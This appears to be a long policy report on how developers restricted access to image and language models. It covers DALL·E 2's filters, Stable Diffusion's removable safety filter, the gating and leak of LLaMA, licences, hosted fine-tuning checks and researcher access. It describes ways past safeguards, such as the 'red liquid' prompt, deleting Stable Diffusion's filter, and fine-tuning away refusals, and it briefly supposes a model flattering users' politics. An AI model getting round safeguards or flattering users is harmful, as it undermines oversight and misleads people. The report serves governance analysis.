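The test also showed that filtering had increased gender bias. When asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, but the filtered one drew almost only men. OpenAI counted words in the captions and found that filtering had cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14 per cent but "man" by only 6 per cent. It suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, or that the classifiers were biased.

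OpenAI corrected for this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its example, a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50 per cent of the cats and 75 per cent of the dogs, leaving a collection that is two-thirds cats. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. To set the weights for real images, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate the probability that an image came from the unfiltered collection, and divided this by the probability that it came from the filtered one. An image with a probability of 0.8 would get a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1 per cent of their original values. OpenAI nevertheless used narrower training filters for its next model, partly to reduce the bias against images of women, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

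Other filters checked users' prompts and uploaded pictures. These filters were easier to improve than the training data, but also easier to get around. Images of blood were against the rules, but NPR showed that users could get a similar picture by asking for "red liquid". The rule on political content covered ballot boxes and protests, so it also stopped a teacher from illustrating a lesson on elections.

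Users who broke the rules could lose their accounts, but the warnings did not always make clear what they had done wrong. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) describes a user who got access in late July after months of waiting, typed what seemed a reasonable prompt, and immediately received a warning that further violations might lead to suspension. According to the paper, neither the warning nor the content policy told users how to comply. One user's experience can't show how often this happened. The threat was serious because OpenAI tied each account to a telephone number and rejected virtual numbers, which made it harder to open a new account.

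### The rate of flagged images

In May, Jang published the only figures on misuse that OpenAI gave during the expansion. Users had made more than three million images, and OpenAI had flagged less than 0.05 per cent of those downloaded or shared publicly as possible violations. Human reviewers confirmed about 30 per cent of the flags, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible.

This works out to fewer than 1.5 confirmed violations per 10,000 images downloaded or shared. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) estimated about 450 violating images by applying the percentages to all three million images. The true number was probably lower, because the percentages covered only images that people had downloaded or shared, and Jang did not say how many of those there were.

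The rate doesn't count prompts that the filters refused, images that users looked at without saving, or violations that OpenAI's system failed to flag. It also comes from a period when OpenAI had asked users not to share realistic images with faces. So the figure is some evidence that a small, selected group rarely misused DALL·E 2 under strict rules, but much weaker evidence of how often the public would misuse it under looser ones.

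### Three rules about faces

OpenAI had separate rules for sharing realistic faces that the model had invented, for uploading photographs of real people, and for asking for public figures. It changed them at different times, and not always in the same direction:

| | Sharing realistic invented faces | Uploading photographs with faces | Asking for public figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | Not allowed | Possible in the early test | Against the rules, but the software blocked only political figures |
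| From 21 June | Allowed | Blocked | All blocked |
| From 19 September | Allowed | Allowed, with the person's consent | Still prohibited |

OpenAI prohibited images of public figures from the start. Smithsonian Magazine's *What Do WALL-E and Salvador Dalí Have in Common?* reported that users could not ask for recognisable people by name. In June OpenAI extended the software block to celebrities and began to reject uploaded faces. In an email quoted in Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People*, it gave these "two new safety measures" as its reason for letting testers share realistic faces. This was a sensible exchange, because an invented face is less likely to deceive anyone about a real person if the user can't start from that person's photograph.

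In September OpenAI dropped one of the two measures and let users upload and edit faces. The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 now lets you upload and edit faces* reports that the company had offered the feature in the early test but removed it for safety reasons. OpenAI's letter to users, quoted in *OpenAI Starts Letting DALL-E 2 Users Edit Faces on Synthetic Images* (2022), said the company had made its filters better at rejecting sexual, political and violent content, reduced false flags, and built new ways to detect and respond to misuse. It also gave examples of how people wanted to use the feature, such as trying out hairstyles or editing the background of a family photograph. Gizmodo mentions a reconstructive surgeon who used DALL·E to help patients visualise their results.

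These are good uses, but OpenAI published no error rates for the new filters. It also required users to have the consent of anyone in an uploaded photograph, which a filter can't detect, because a picture of a willing friend may look much the same as one of an unwilling former partner. Microsoft had asked for a recorded statement from anyone whose voice a customer wanted to synthesise, whereas OpenAI relied on the user's word.

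OpenAI ended the ban on commercial use in July, citing demand from users who said they wanted to illustrate children's books and design characters for games. It gave users the right to sell their images, including those made during the preview.

### Google's papers and fixed demonstrations

Google had comparable models but was slower to let people use them. It described Imagen in May 2022 and Parti in June, with sample pictures, but withheld the models and their code, citing the risk of misuse and the biases such models learn from images collected on the web. The Washington Post's *AI can now create any image in seconds* (2022) reported that Google and Meta said their image generators weren't ready for the public.

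Withholding a model prevents its misuse, but the developer learns only from its own staff and invited testers. The developer also chooses the sample pictures, and outsiders can't check whether they are typical. A paper about the model can still help competitors by explaining how it works.

Google's release of LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, fell between publishing a paper and opening a service to everyone. In August 2022, Google began admitting small groups of people in the United States to AI Test Kitchen, an app with three demonstrations. In "Imagine It", the user named a place and LaMDA described it. In "List It", the user gave a goal and LaMDA divided it into smaller tasks. In "Talk About It", LaMDA talked about dogs and was supposed to return to them if the user changed the subject.

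A fixed demonstration makes failures easier to recognise and count. If LaMDA starts to discuss an election in the conversation about dogs, it has failed, and nobody needs to judge whether its political opinion was acceptable. Google could also give the same task to a later version of LaMDA and see whether it strayed less often. With an open prompt box, people ask for different things over time, so violations may fall only because the users have changed.

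An open prompt box is better than a prepared demonstration for discovering what people want and which dangers the developer has overlooked. DALL·E 2's users included surgeons, chefs, and couples looking for wedding ring ideas. Jang told NPR that there were "a lot of unknown unknowns", and a developer can't write a demonstration for a use it hasn't thought of. A conversation about dogs could not have revealed that people would ask for red liquid to get images of blood.

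OpenAI's Sam Altman made this argument to The Washington Post, saying that a developer has to learn "from contact with reality". Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, replied in the same article that this was no longer the early internet, "where we can't see what the bad things are". Both have a point. OpenAI could discover that people would make fake pornography without having a million users, but it needed some unsupervised users to learn how they would get past the filter. This supports giving a limited number of users access to a prompt box, as OpenAI was already doing in May.

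In November, Google added Imagen to AI Test Kitchen, again in a restricted form. Users could design a city or dress a cartoon monster by choosing from set options. This prevented them from requesting a photograph of a senator, for example, but also from making most of the things that had attracted people to DALL·E 2.

### Stable Diffusion and its removable filter

Stability AI publicly released the weights of Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022, shortly after the leak. Anyone with a good graphics card could then make images at home without an account, a quota or anyone monitoring their use, though the licence still prohibited various harmful uses.

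The published software included a safety filter, a separate program that checked each finished image and replaced it with a black one if it appeared to be sexual. The model could still produce such images, and a user could turn off the filter by changing a few lines of code, without retraining the model. DALL·E 2's filters ran on OpenAI's servers, so users could try to fool them but could not delete them.

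People also had innocent reasons for removing the filter. *Composition and Deformance* (2023) tried to illustrate poems with Stable Diffusion, two lines at a time. The filter labelled images from most of the prompts as harmful, even when the lines contained nothing suggestive. This left far fewer than the intended 16 pictures per prompt, and the project gave up on the model. Someone else in that position might have switched off the filter, so removing it isn't good evidence of bad intentions.

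Others used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people. Within weeks of its release, Verdict (2022) called deepfaked pornography "a sad staple" of DALL·E 2's alternatives, including Stable Diffusion. We can infer from this that the abuse was conspicuous, but not how many people were responsible or how many were victims. No company could count the images, because most never passed through a company's server.

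*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found no evidence that people had managed to use DALL·E 2 on a large scale to make intimate images of particular individuals without their consent, although researchers had got some explicit images past its safeguards. The two models did similar work in the same months, so they are the nearest thing in these early cases to a comparison between hosting and publication, and the result favours hosting, at least for this kind of abuse.

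But the comparison probably exaggerates what OpenAI's controls achieved. People who wanted such images had little reason to try to get around OpenAI's filters once they could download Stable Diffusion, so some of DALL·E 2's good record may be due to its competitor. Misuse of DALL·E 2 was also visible mainly to OpenAI, whereas Stable Diffusion's users shared methods and pictures on public forums. The models' training data differed too. OpenAI had removed explicit images from DALL·E 2's training data, which would have made the model worse at producing them even if somebody had stolen the weights.

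Stability AI later adopted this control itself, filtering explicit images out of the training data for version 2.0, released in November. This was harder to undo than a separate filter, because a user would have to train the model to produce such images. The change did not affect copies of the first version that people already had.

### Better safeguards or more competition

OpenAI said it opened DALL·E 2 because its safeguards had improved. *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) credits "learning from real-world use" with making wider access possible, and mentions more robust filters and new ways to detect misuse. The alternative explanation is that OpenAI was losing users to competitors that let people in immediately. Midjourney, a hosted image generator, had opened to the public on 12 July, eight days before OpenAI announced its million invitations, and Stable Diffusion's weights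 came out five weeks before the waiting list ended.

There is good evidence that the safeguards did change. In June OpenAI started blocking celebrities and uploaded faces, even though people were already using DALL·E mini, a free and much cruder imitation. A company that cared only about keeping up with competitors would hardly have added restrictions then. OpenAI also kept its ban on public figures in September, even though the ban was an obvious disadvantage against Stable Diffusion.

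It is harder to show that the improvements were large enough to justify each expansion. Jang's rate of flagged images came two months before the million invitations, and OpenAI did not publish a newer one. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* accompanied the July expansion and reported a measurement of bias. After OpenAI began adjusting how the system handled prompts that didn't specify a person's race or gender, users were 12 times as likely to say that the results included people of diverse backgrounds. That improved the product, but it has little to do with whether a million more people would make deceptive pictures.

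OpenAI was also thinking about competition from the beginning. Miles Brundage, its head of policy research, told Vox in the spring that some of its researchers were keen to release DALL·E 2 because "others were catching up", which helps to explain why the preview happened at all. OpenAI acknowledged in its document on the model's risks that the preview might in turn lead others to invest more in similar technology.

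Competition explains the timing of some decisions better than others. The release of Stable Diffusion's weights can't have caused the July expansion, which came a month earlier, though OpenAI may have known that competitors were coming. Midjourney opened eight days before the expansion and could have influenced it, but OpenAI probably needed longer than that to prepare a price list and a million invitations. OpenAI brought back face uploads and ended the waiting list about a month after Stable Diffusion's release. It may have been responding to that release, or its new detection system may have happened to be ready in September.

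Money and computing power explain the July expansion at least as well as safeguards or competition do. In its own history of the release, OpenAI says pricing "enabled onboarding over 1 million users". If OpenAI needed some users to pay before its servers could support more people, the waiting list would have stayed long even with perfect filters and no competitors.

OpenAI's decision to allow face uploads is the hardest to explain by safeguards alone. In June it had presented the block on these uploads as a protection that made it safe to share realistic faces. Three months later it removed the block without publishing any test of the new detection methods that replaced it. Those methods may have been good enough, and OpenAI could have provided evidence of this by publishing September's rate of flagged images alongside May's, with separate figures for uploaded faces.

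## Model weights given to approved applicants, 2022–2024

Some developers wanted outside researchers to have a whole model, including the parts that an API hides, but did not want to publish it. They sent the weights only to people who applied and accepted a licence. Applicants explained who they were and what they wanted to study, and the developer checked their answers and sent a download link to those it approved. These applicants then ran the model on their own computers, where the developer couldn't see their prompts or the model's outputs.

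This is not structured access in Shevlane's sense, because the recipient possesses the model. It does use some of the same controls, but few of them work well after the download:

| Control | What happens once the applicant has the weights |
|---|---|
| Checks on identity and purpose | They cover the person who applied, but not anyone who later gets a copy |
| Licence terms | They still bind the recipient, but the developer may never hear of a breach |
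| Filtered training data | The gaps remain until somebody trains the model on the missing material |
| Training to refuse requests | It works until somebody fine-tunes it away |
| Content filter | It works only if the user installs it and leaves it on |
| Monitoring and quotas | They end |
| Withdrawal of access | The developer can end the licence, but the recipient still has the file |

The developer therefore has to get the admission decision right, because it can't correct a mistake later by closing an account.

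### OPT-175B

Meta announced OPT-175B on 3 May 2022, having built it to match GPT-3, with the same number of parameters. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) reported in *OPT* that the model roughly matched GPT-3 on ten standard language tasks and did worse on three. Meta let anyone download the smaller versions, with up to 66 billion parameters, but people had to apply for the largest.

Academic researchers, industry research laboratories, and people working in government or civil society could apply for the weights of OPT-175B. Zhang and colleagues wanted more people to be able to study large models and to spare other laboratories the cost and carbon emissions of training their own. They limited the model to non-commercial research so that people would measure its weaknesses before anyone built products on it.

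OPT-175B was more likely than GPT-3 to produce toxic text. The researchers had deliberately not tried to fix this, because their main aim was to replicate GPT-3. That made sense for a model meant for people who study toxicity, but it left the model with little built-in protection against misuse, so Meta had to rely on its choice of applicants and on the licence.

Meta (2022) reports that more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for access by 26 July, and that it had approved 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities. We can't calculate an acceptance rate from these figures, because several people may have applied from one university and some requests were probably still pending. Meta gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, used an email address from a university or industry laboratory, and described their research in detail. Its staff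 checked each form for consistency before sending the link.

These criteria are a reasonable test of whether someone is a researcher, but they disadvantage students who haven't published yet and don't measure how carefully an applicant will protect the model weights.

The licence did not fill this gap. Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) prohibited commercial, military and surveillance uses, among others. It ended automatically if the recipient broke its terms, and Meta could end it at any time by giving notice. But it did not require recipients to store the weights securely, keep records of who used them, or delete them when the licence ended, and it gave Meta no right of inspection. It let recipients distribute the software for their own non-commercial research but not transfer or sublicense the licence, which may well have left researchers unsure whether they could send the model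 to a colleague at another university.

Many people whom Meta would have approved lacked the hardware to run OPT-175B. Meta said in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) that the model could run on 16 Nvidia V100 graphics processors, which was efficient for its size but more than many universities could spare. Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in *GPT-Free*, said he would love to use the model but that few research labs had the infrastructure. Anyone with a stolen copy would have faced the same obstacle.

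### LLaMA's first week

Meta used almost the same procedure for LLaMA, a family of four language models that it announced on 24 February 2023. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta said it would decide on access case by case and named the same groups of eligible researchers. The *LLaMA License Agreement* repeats most of the OPT licence word for word, including the clause on distribution.

LLaMA was much easier to run than OPT-175B. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper describing the models, reported that the version with 13 billion parameters outperformed GPT-3 at less than a tenth of its size. That version could run on a single A100, a data-centre processor that anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour. A leaked copy would therefore be useful to far more people.

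On 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, where AI Dungeon players' private stories had also appeared. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer, compared the leaked weights with the ones Meta distributed and found that they matched. The link was a torrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no single website from which Meta could have had the weights removed.

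Meta tried to limit the spread by sending GitHub a copyright complaint about one user's copy, which then went offline, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but said that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness.

After the leak, the licence mainly restrained people who intended to obey it. Researchers at Stanford University had fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions to make Alpaca. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, they held back Alpaca's weights while they discussed it with Meta, although anyone willing to ignore the licence could already download LLaMA. In *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", still relatively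 closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it.

To prevent a leak, Meta would have needed every recipient to be careful, which becomes less likely as the number of recipients grows. Suppose each of the 668 entities approved for OPT-175B had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999⁶⁶⁸, or about 49 per cent. With 5,000 recipients, it would be over 99 per cent. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but a developer would have to choose recipients extraordinarily well to prevent a leak among thousands of copies. Meta later said it had received more than 100,000 requests for LLaMA.

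Harm from the leak is much harder to establish than the leak itself. Some security researchers predicted a wave of personalised spam and phishing. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in The Verge, replied that people had been predicting malicious use of language models for some time and that there didn't seem to be any documented cases. Their remark came within days of the leak, too early to be much evidence about LLaMA, and spam messages don't show which model wrote them. LLaMA took some technical skill to set up and had not been trained as a chatbot.

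Stella Biderman, director of the research group EleutherAI, thought the leak would do harm even without misuse, by reducing trust between companies and the academics they share models with and making it harder for people to release things. But Meta released its next model more freely.

### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely and appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to prevent a leak. These were good questions because Meta had published such figures for OPT-175B, and the answers would help show whether Meta had vetted applicants carelessly or whether even careful vetting had failed.

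The senators also complained that LLaMA would write a message in which the sender pretends to be the recipient's son and to need money, whereas ChatGPT refused. This is a weaker criticism of the release, because a determined fraudster with the weights could have undone any training to refuse.

The senators' most useful question was whether Meta had considered giving researchers an API, or letting them run the model in a restricted environment on Meta's own computers. Meta would have kept control of the weights under either option, but might have ruled out some of the research it wanted to encourage, since some experiments require access to a model's internals. The senators recognised this, and wrote that having the full model allows kinds of testing that are harder with closed systems.

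VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use. In its announcement, Meta (2023) cited the demand for the first LLaMA and argued that openness was safer because many developers could test the models and fix problems quickly. It did not mention the leak, so we can only guess how much the leak contributed to the decision. But Meta had learned that its approval process created work for honest applicants without keeping the weights private.

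Llama 2 users still had to give Meta their contact details and follow an acceptable use policy, and they could not use the model to improve other large language models. Meta no longer checked whether ordinary users were suitable recipients, but it required companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. This rule affected only a few of Meta's largest competitors.

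### BLOOM's public weights and restrictive licence

BigScience, an open research collaboration, had already tried restricting how people used a model without restricting who could get it. Its language model BLOOM came out in the same year as OPT-175B and was almost the same size, with 176 billion parameters. Anyone could download the weights without applying, but had to accept a licence with 13 restrictions on the model's use. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper describing the model, says the restrictions came from the intended uses and limitations in its documentation and from the project's ethical charter. BigScience released the source code separately under an ordinary open-source licence, so the restrictions applied only to the model.

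BLOOM's licence gave users more freedom than Meta's. A company could build a product on BLOOM if it avoided the prohibited uses, while Meta excluded all commercial use of OPT-175B. BigScience also did not have to review thousands of application forms, but it could not turn anyone away and had no list of approved recipients to contact if something went wrong.

In *Stronger Together*, Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues (2023) defend this kind of licence as one part of a system in which ethical charters, licences and technical documentation complement one another. They argue that a charter alone is often too vague to act on. A licence can turn a value into a specific obligation, and documentation can show users where the model is likely to fail. This may well help a conscientious user who is unsure what is acceptable, but it doesn't help the developer identify users who aren't conscientious.

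People who break a model's licence terms are still difficult to find. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Nearly 650,000 had a licence, and about 12 per cent of these licences restricted how people could use the model. The researchers support such licences, but describe the tools for tracking whether users comply as "severely lacking". Existing software can scan a product for licensed code, but is less able to tell whether someone is using that code for harassment or for research on harassment. The researchers suggest better channels for public complaints, and ways to identify a model from its behaviour or output.

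Meta would have had the same difficulty with OPT-175B. Its application process recorded who had agreed to follow the rules, which might help Meta investigate a complaint, but someone would first have to notice the violation and report it.

### AlphaFold 3, on a server and then on request

Google DeepMind tried both hosting and gated weights with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules, such as DNA and potential drugs. When the company described the model in *Nature* in May 2024, it published neither the code nor the weights. Scientists could use the model for free through a website, AlphaFold Server, but only for non-commercial work and at first for only ten jobs a day. They also had to choose small molecules from a fixed list, so they could not test how a new drug candidate might bind to a protein.

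These limits were effective, since users could not add a molecule to the list, just as Google's customers could not add a face to its gallery of celebrities. They also protected a business interest, because Google DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the technology to develop drugs.

Many scientists objected that they could not check the published results. In an open letter to *Nature*, they complained that the journal had accepted the paper without the code that others would need to test and build on it. The website was a poor substitute for the code. A researcher limited to ten jobs a day would need 40 days to repeat a test on 400 structures, for example, and could not include any molecule missing from the list. She also couldn't look inside the model or change part of it to find out why a prediction had failed.

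Google DeepMind promised to release the code for AlphaFold 3 within six months and did so in November 2024. Anyone could download the code, but the company gave the weights only to academic researchers who requested them, for non-commercial use. Approved scientists could now run as many jobs as their computers allowed, on any molecule. Google DeepMind could no longer see those jobs, and it had to trust the scientists not to pass the weights to a drug company.

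The objection applies to hosting in general, but it was especially strong here because Google DeepMind was making scientific claims in a journal. A company that sells access to a writing assistant doesn't owe its customers the means to reproduce a paper. In May, Google DeepMind might have satisfied more critics by giving a few independent laboratories a higher quota and a free choice of molecules on its own servers, though the laboratories still could not have changed the model.

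Later in November, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, which they reported to be about as accurate as AlphaFold 3. Anyone could download its weights and use them commercially, so a drug company that could not get AlphaFold 3 had an alternative within weeks.

### When an open model catches up

As with GPT-2, restricting access to a model does little to prevent misuse once a comparable one is openly available. Requiring applications may still protect the developer's business, but it also delays honest applicants.

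Models with shared weights once took much longer to catch up with closed ones. OpenAI opened its GPT-3 API in June 2020. Meta announced OPT-175B almost 23 months later, and people still had to apply for access. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models lagged about four months behind the best closed ones. The estimate is based on how long open models take to match closed models' scores on an index of general capability, which combines results from many benchmarks. The GPT-3 figure is a single case and was not measured on that index, but the difference is large enough to matter.

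If the lag is four months and a developer takes two months to write its criteria and review the first applications, half of the useful period is over before any approved applicant gets the model. Rushing the vetting would make a leak more likely.

An average across many benchmarks can mislead about a particular danger. An open model might match a closed one in mathematics and general knowledge but be much worse at hacking, or the other way round. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has made an estimate that covers only cyber tasks. This is more relevant to a developer who wants to restrict a model because it is good at hacking, but of little use to one worried about biology.

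Both estimates also assume that access to the closed model remains restricted. Competitors needed almost two years to match GPT-3 with OPT-175B, but LLaMA's weights became public after seven days.

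## Fine-tuning and research access, 2021–2026

A developer can help researchers without sending them a model's weights, either by showing them part of its inner workings through an interface or by letting them adapt it on the developer's servers. In practice, customers were better able to adapt hosted models than researchers were to study their inner workings.

### From text to weights

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, sort access into five kinds: sampling a model's output, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and getting supporting material such as training data or related models. The main forms can be put in a rough order of depth:

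| What the user gets | What the user can learn | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Text | How the model answers particular prompts | The prompt |
| Token probabilities | How close the model came to answering differently | The prompt, and sometimes the way the software picks each token |
| Hosted fine-tuning | How further training alters the model, and which abilities it brings out | The behaviour of a private copy, within the provider's limits |
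| Activations | What happens inside the model as it processes a prompt | With permission to edit them, the course of that processing |
| Weights | Everything the model computes | Everything |

Activations are the numbers a model computes while working on one prompt, whereas the weights stay the same from one prompt to the next.

Token probabilities can reveal differences that don't appear in a model's text output. Suppose a bank asks a model for a yes or no on two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and gets yes for both. The probabilities might show that "yes" had a 97 per cent chance for one name and 56 per cent for the other. A small change in wording could then turn the second answer into a no. The bank could also find this gap by asking many times, but that would cost more.

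The order is only rough, because permission to see a model's internals is separate from permission to change them. A customer can fine-tune a hosted model without seeing its weights. A researcher can also switch off part of a model to find out what that part contributes, and Bucknall and Trager point out that this can be informative even if the developer never reveals the original values.

### Fine-tuning on the provider's servers

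OpenAI offered some fine-tuning from the beginning. In its June 2020 launch post, *OpenAI API*, it said customers could improve the model's performance on a task by training it on their own examples or on human feedback. In December 2021 it opened GPT-3 fine-tuning to API customers generally. A customer uploaded a file of examples, and OpenAI trained and hosted a private version of the model, which the customer could use without receiving its weights.

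Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, as Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. A provider that sells fine-tuning therefore has to allow some alterations and prevent others. Shevlane anticipated this in *Structured access*, suggesting that the developer could vet proposed modifications on safety and ethical grounds. Players of AI Dungeon showed why such vetting is needed when they found unsafe material in the examples Latitude had used for fine-tuning.

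OpenAI gradually added checks on fine-tuning. When it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it screened customers' training data with its Moderation endpoint and a system based on GPT-4. When it opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning a year later, it said it also ran automated safety evaluations on the tuned models and monitored their use. According to its later documentation, OpenAI tested each finished model in 13 categories of harm and blocked the model if too many answers in any category failed. Anthropic was more selective about which model customers could tune. In 2024 it offered fine-tuning through Amazon's cloud for Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in its range.

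The three checks complement one another. Screening the data takes little effort and happens before training, but the provider's main concern is the model that training produces. Testing the finished model addresses that concern more directly, though it covers only the questions the testers thought to include. Monitoring covers what people actually ask, but only once the tuned model is in use.

Screening also hinders some good projects. A company that wants to train a model to recognise hate speech has to upload hate speech, and a filter that checks only the examples may well reject them. To avoid this, the provider would have to ask what the model is for, as OpenAI's reviewers once did for every GPT-3 application.

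### Copying through the interface

Distillation, or training a new model on a hosted model's answers, gives providers a reason to limit even shallow access and a stronger reason to limit deep access. Bucknall and Trager add that disclosing even a model's size can encourage competitors to build one as large. Shevlane's question of how much a developer can reveal before others can copy the model was still open in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024).

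Providers' early defences were contracts and quotas, and later they also began to show users less. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and withheld the full text, citing competitive advantage as one reason. The full text would have interested safety researchers as well as competitors.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a per-account quota might not have stopped them. Anthropic said it had built systems to detect such use, was sharing information with other companies, and had tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which people often exploited to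 open false accounts.

The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that people linked to DeepSeek had tried to get around its access restrictions, partly by using intermediaries that hid the source of their requests. A provider can't solve this by checking only its direct customers, which is another argument for OpenAI's decision to review companies that pass on access to its models.

Both statements come from companies that compete with the firms they accused, and outsiders can't inspect the account records. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much they improved the other models. But Anthropic's response also affects people who have no interest in building a rival to Claude, such as students, who now have to prove more to get an educational account.

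### OpenAI's first academic programme

Academics need access to companies' models because they can rarely build comparable ones. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) found that academic laboratories' share of notable models that used unusually large amounts of computing for their time fell from around 65 per cent in the early 2010s to about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. Of 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, industrial laboratories working alone produced 16 and academic institutions working alone produced one.

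OpenAI started an academic access programme for GPT-3 in 2020. By September it had tens of thousands of applicants, but it was starting with "a very limited number of researchers", according to *OpenAI API*. It already had results from partners at the Middlebury Institute, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and it prioritised research on fairness and representation.

Bias was a well-founded concern with GPT-3, but a company that prioritizes one subject also influences which of its model's faults outsiders find first. A researcher who wanted to know whether GPT-3 repeated private information from its training data had a weaker case for access.

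The company later invited a wider range of work. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, from the GPT-3 period, offered subsidised access for research on subjects including misuse, robustness and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally). OpenAI said it would reply only to applicants it selected. It welcomed publications but said it might "want to take appropriate actions to protect our users" if they concerned security or misuse. The policy didn't specify these actions or how long they might take, although it is reasonable to ask for time to fix a fault.

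OpenAI also invited more interpretability research than its access could support. One of its questions was how the models work "mechanistically", but subsidized API access gave researchers mainly text and some probabilities.

### The withdrawal of Codex

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI told users of Codex, its code-writing model, that it would withdraw it on 23 March. Researchers had used Codex in many published studies, and anyone who wanted to repeat one had three days to do it. When Google later discontinued its celebrity recognition feature, it gave users a year's notice.

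OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 Turbo as a replacement for Codex. That may have suited a company that only wanted working code, but not a researcher trying to repeat a study. If Codex reportedly solved 40 of 100 programming problems in the original study and GPT-3.5 Turbo solves 55, the researcher still can't tell whether the original figure was correct.

After researchers objected, OpenAI said it would keep Codex available to them through its Researcher Access Program. They could then repeat studies of Codex, but only with OpenAI's permission. By contrast, anyone with a copy of GPT-2 can repeat an experiment on it without asking OpenAI.

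The problem extended beyond Codex. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) observed that researchers benefit from studying older models after newer ones come out, but developers often make them unavailable. Keeping every model running would take up servers that a provider could use for paying customers. A service just for researchers would be cheaper because it would have fewer users, and they can tolerate delays.

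Researchers also need to know which model they are using. One interviewee told Bucknall and Trager that it had been "hugely helpful" when OpenAI published a list matching the models in its papers to the names in its API.

### What researchers said they needed

Bucknall and Trager collected 66 papers on AI safety, starting with publications since 2020 from five organisations (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture) and adding papers that cited them. They also interviewed 12 researchers about their experience.

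Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 used only models their own organisations had built. Of the 18 papers by academics, ten used only openly available models and five used only an API. Five of the 15 papers that evaluated models' abilities or safety relied on an API alone, but none of the 19 papers on alignment (making models behave as people want) or the 25 on interpretability did. Almost three-quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning.

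Because the search began with companies' own publications, these numbers probably exaggerate how much safety research happens inside companies. They also leave out projects that people gave up for lack of access. In the interviews, seven researchers, all academics, said that access often decided whether they pursued a project. One group wanted to study how models keep track of what a word such as "x" stands for, but the open models they could use weren't good enough at the task to be worth studying.

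Missing information could undermine a study that did go ahead. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's behaviour to a particular kind of training, and learned after publication that the model had never had that training.

Researchers who tested models' behaviour could do useful work with text alone, though some struggled to afford enough samples for a reliable result. Interpretability research needed the most access, but in 2023 its methods were too immature for the largest models, so researchers mostly worked on small ones. The interviewees disagreed about how soon this would change.

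Bucknall and Trager recommended a separate "research API" that would offer more information about the models, token probabilities, stable versions, fine-tuning, and families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. The more sensitive features would be available only to researchers who had earned trust and whose projects required them. A board independent of the company's own research could decide on applications. Bucknall and Trager acknowledge that confidentiality agreements might limit what researchers could publish.

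### Whether auditors need to look inside

Audits are meant to tell people whether they can rely on a model, so an auditor's access affects the public too. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than black-box access, which lets them see only a model's outputs. They reported in January 2024 that outside audits of the most advanced private models had, as far as was publicly known, relied mainly on black-box access.

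The paper mainly argues that finding a harmful answer shows that a problem exists, but finding none shows very little, because nobody can try every possible prompt. Looking inside a model may provide evidence that a problem is absent. The paper gives the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. With text alone, an auditor can only compare the answers given to conservatives and liberals. With access to the model's internal activations, the auditor can train a small program to guess from them which kind of user the model is talking to. If the program can't, the model is less likely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

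This evidence is also limited. The program may fail because it is badly designed, and even if it succeeds, the model may recognise a user's politics without flattering anyone. Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect.

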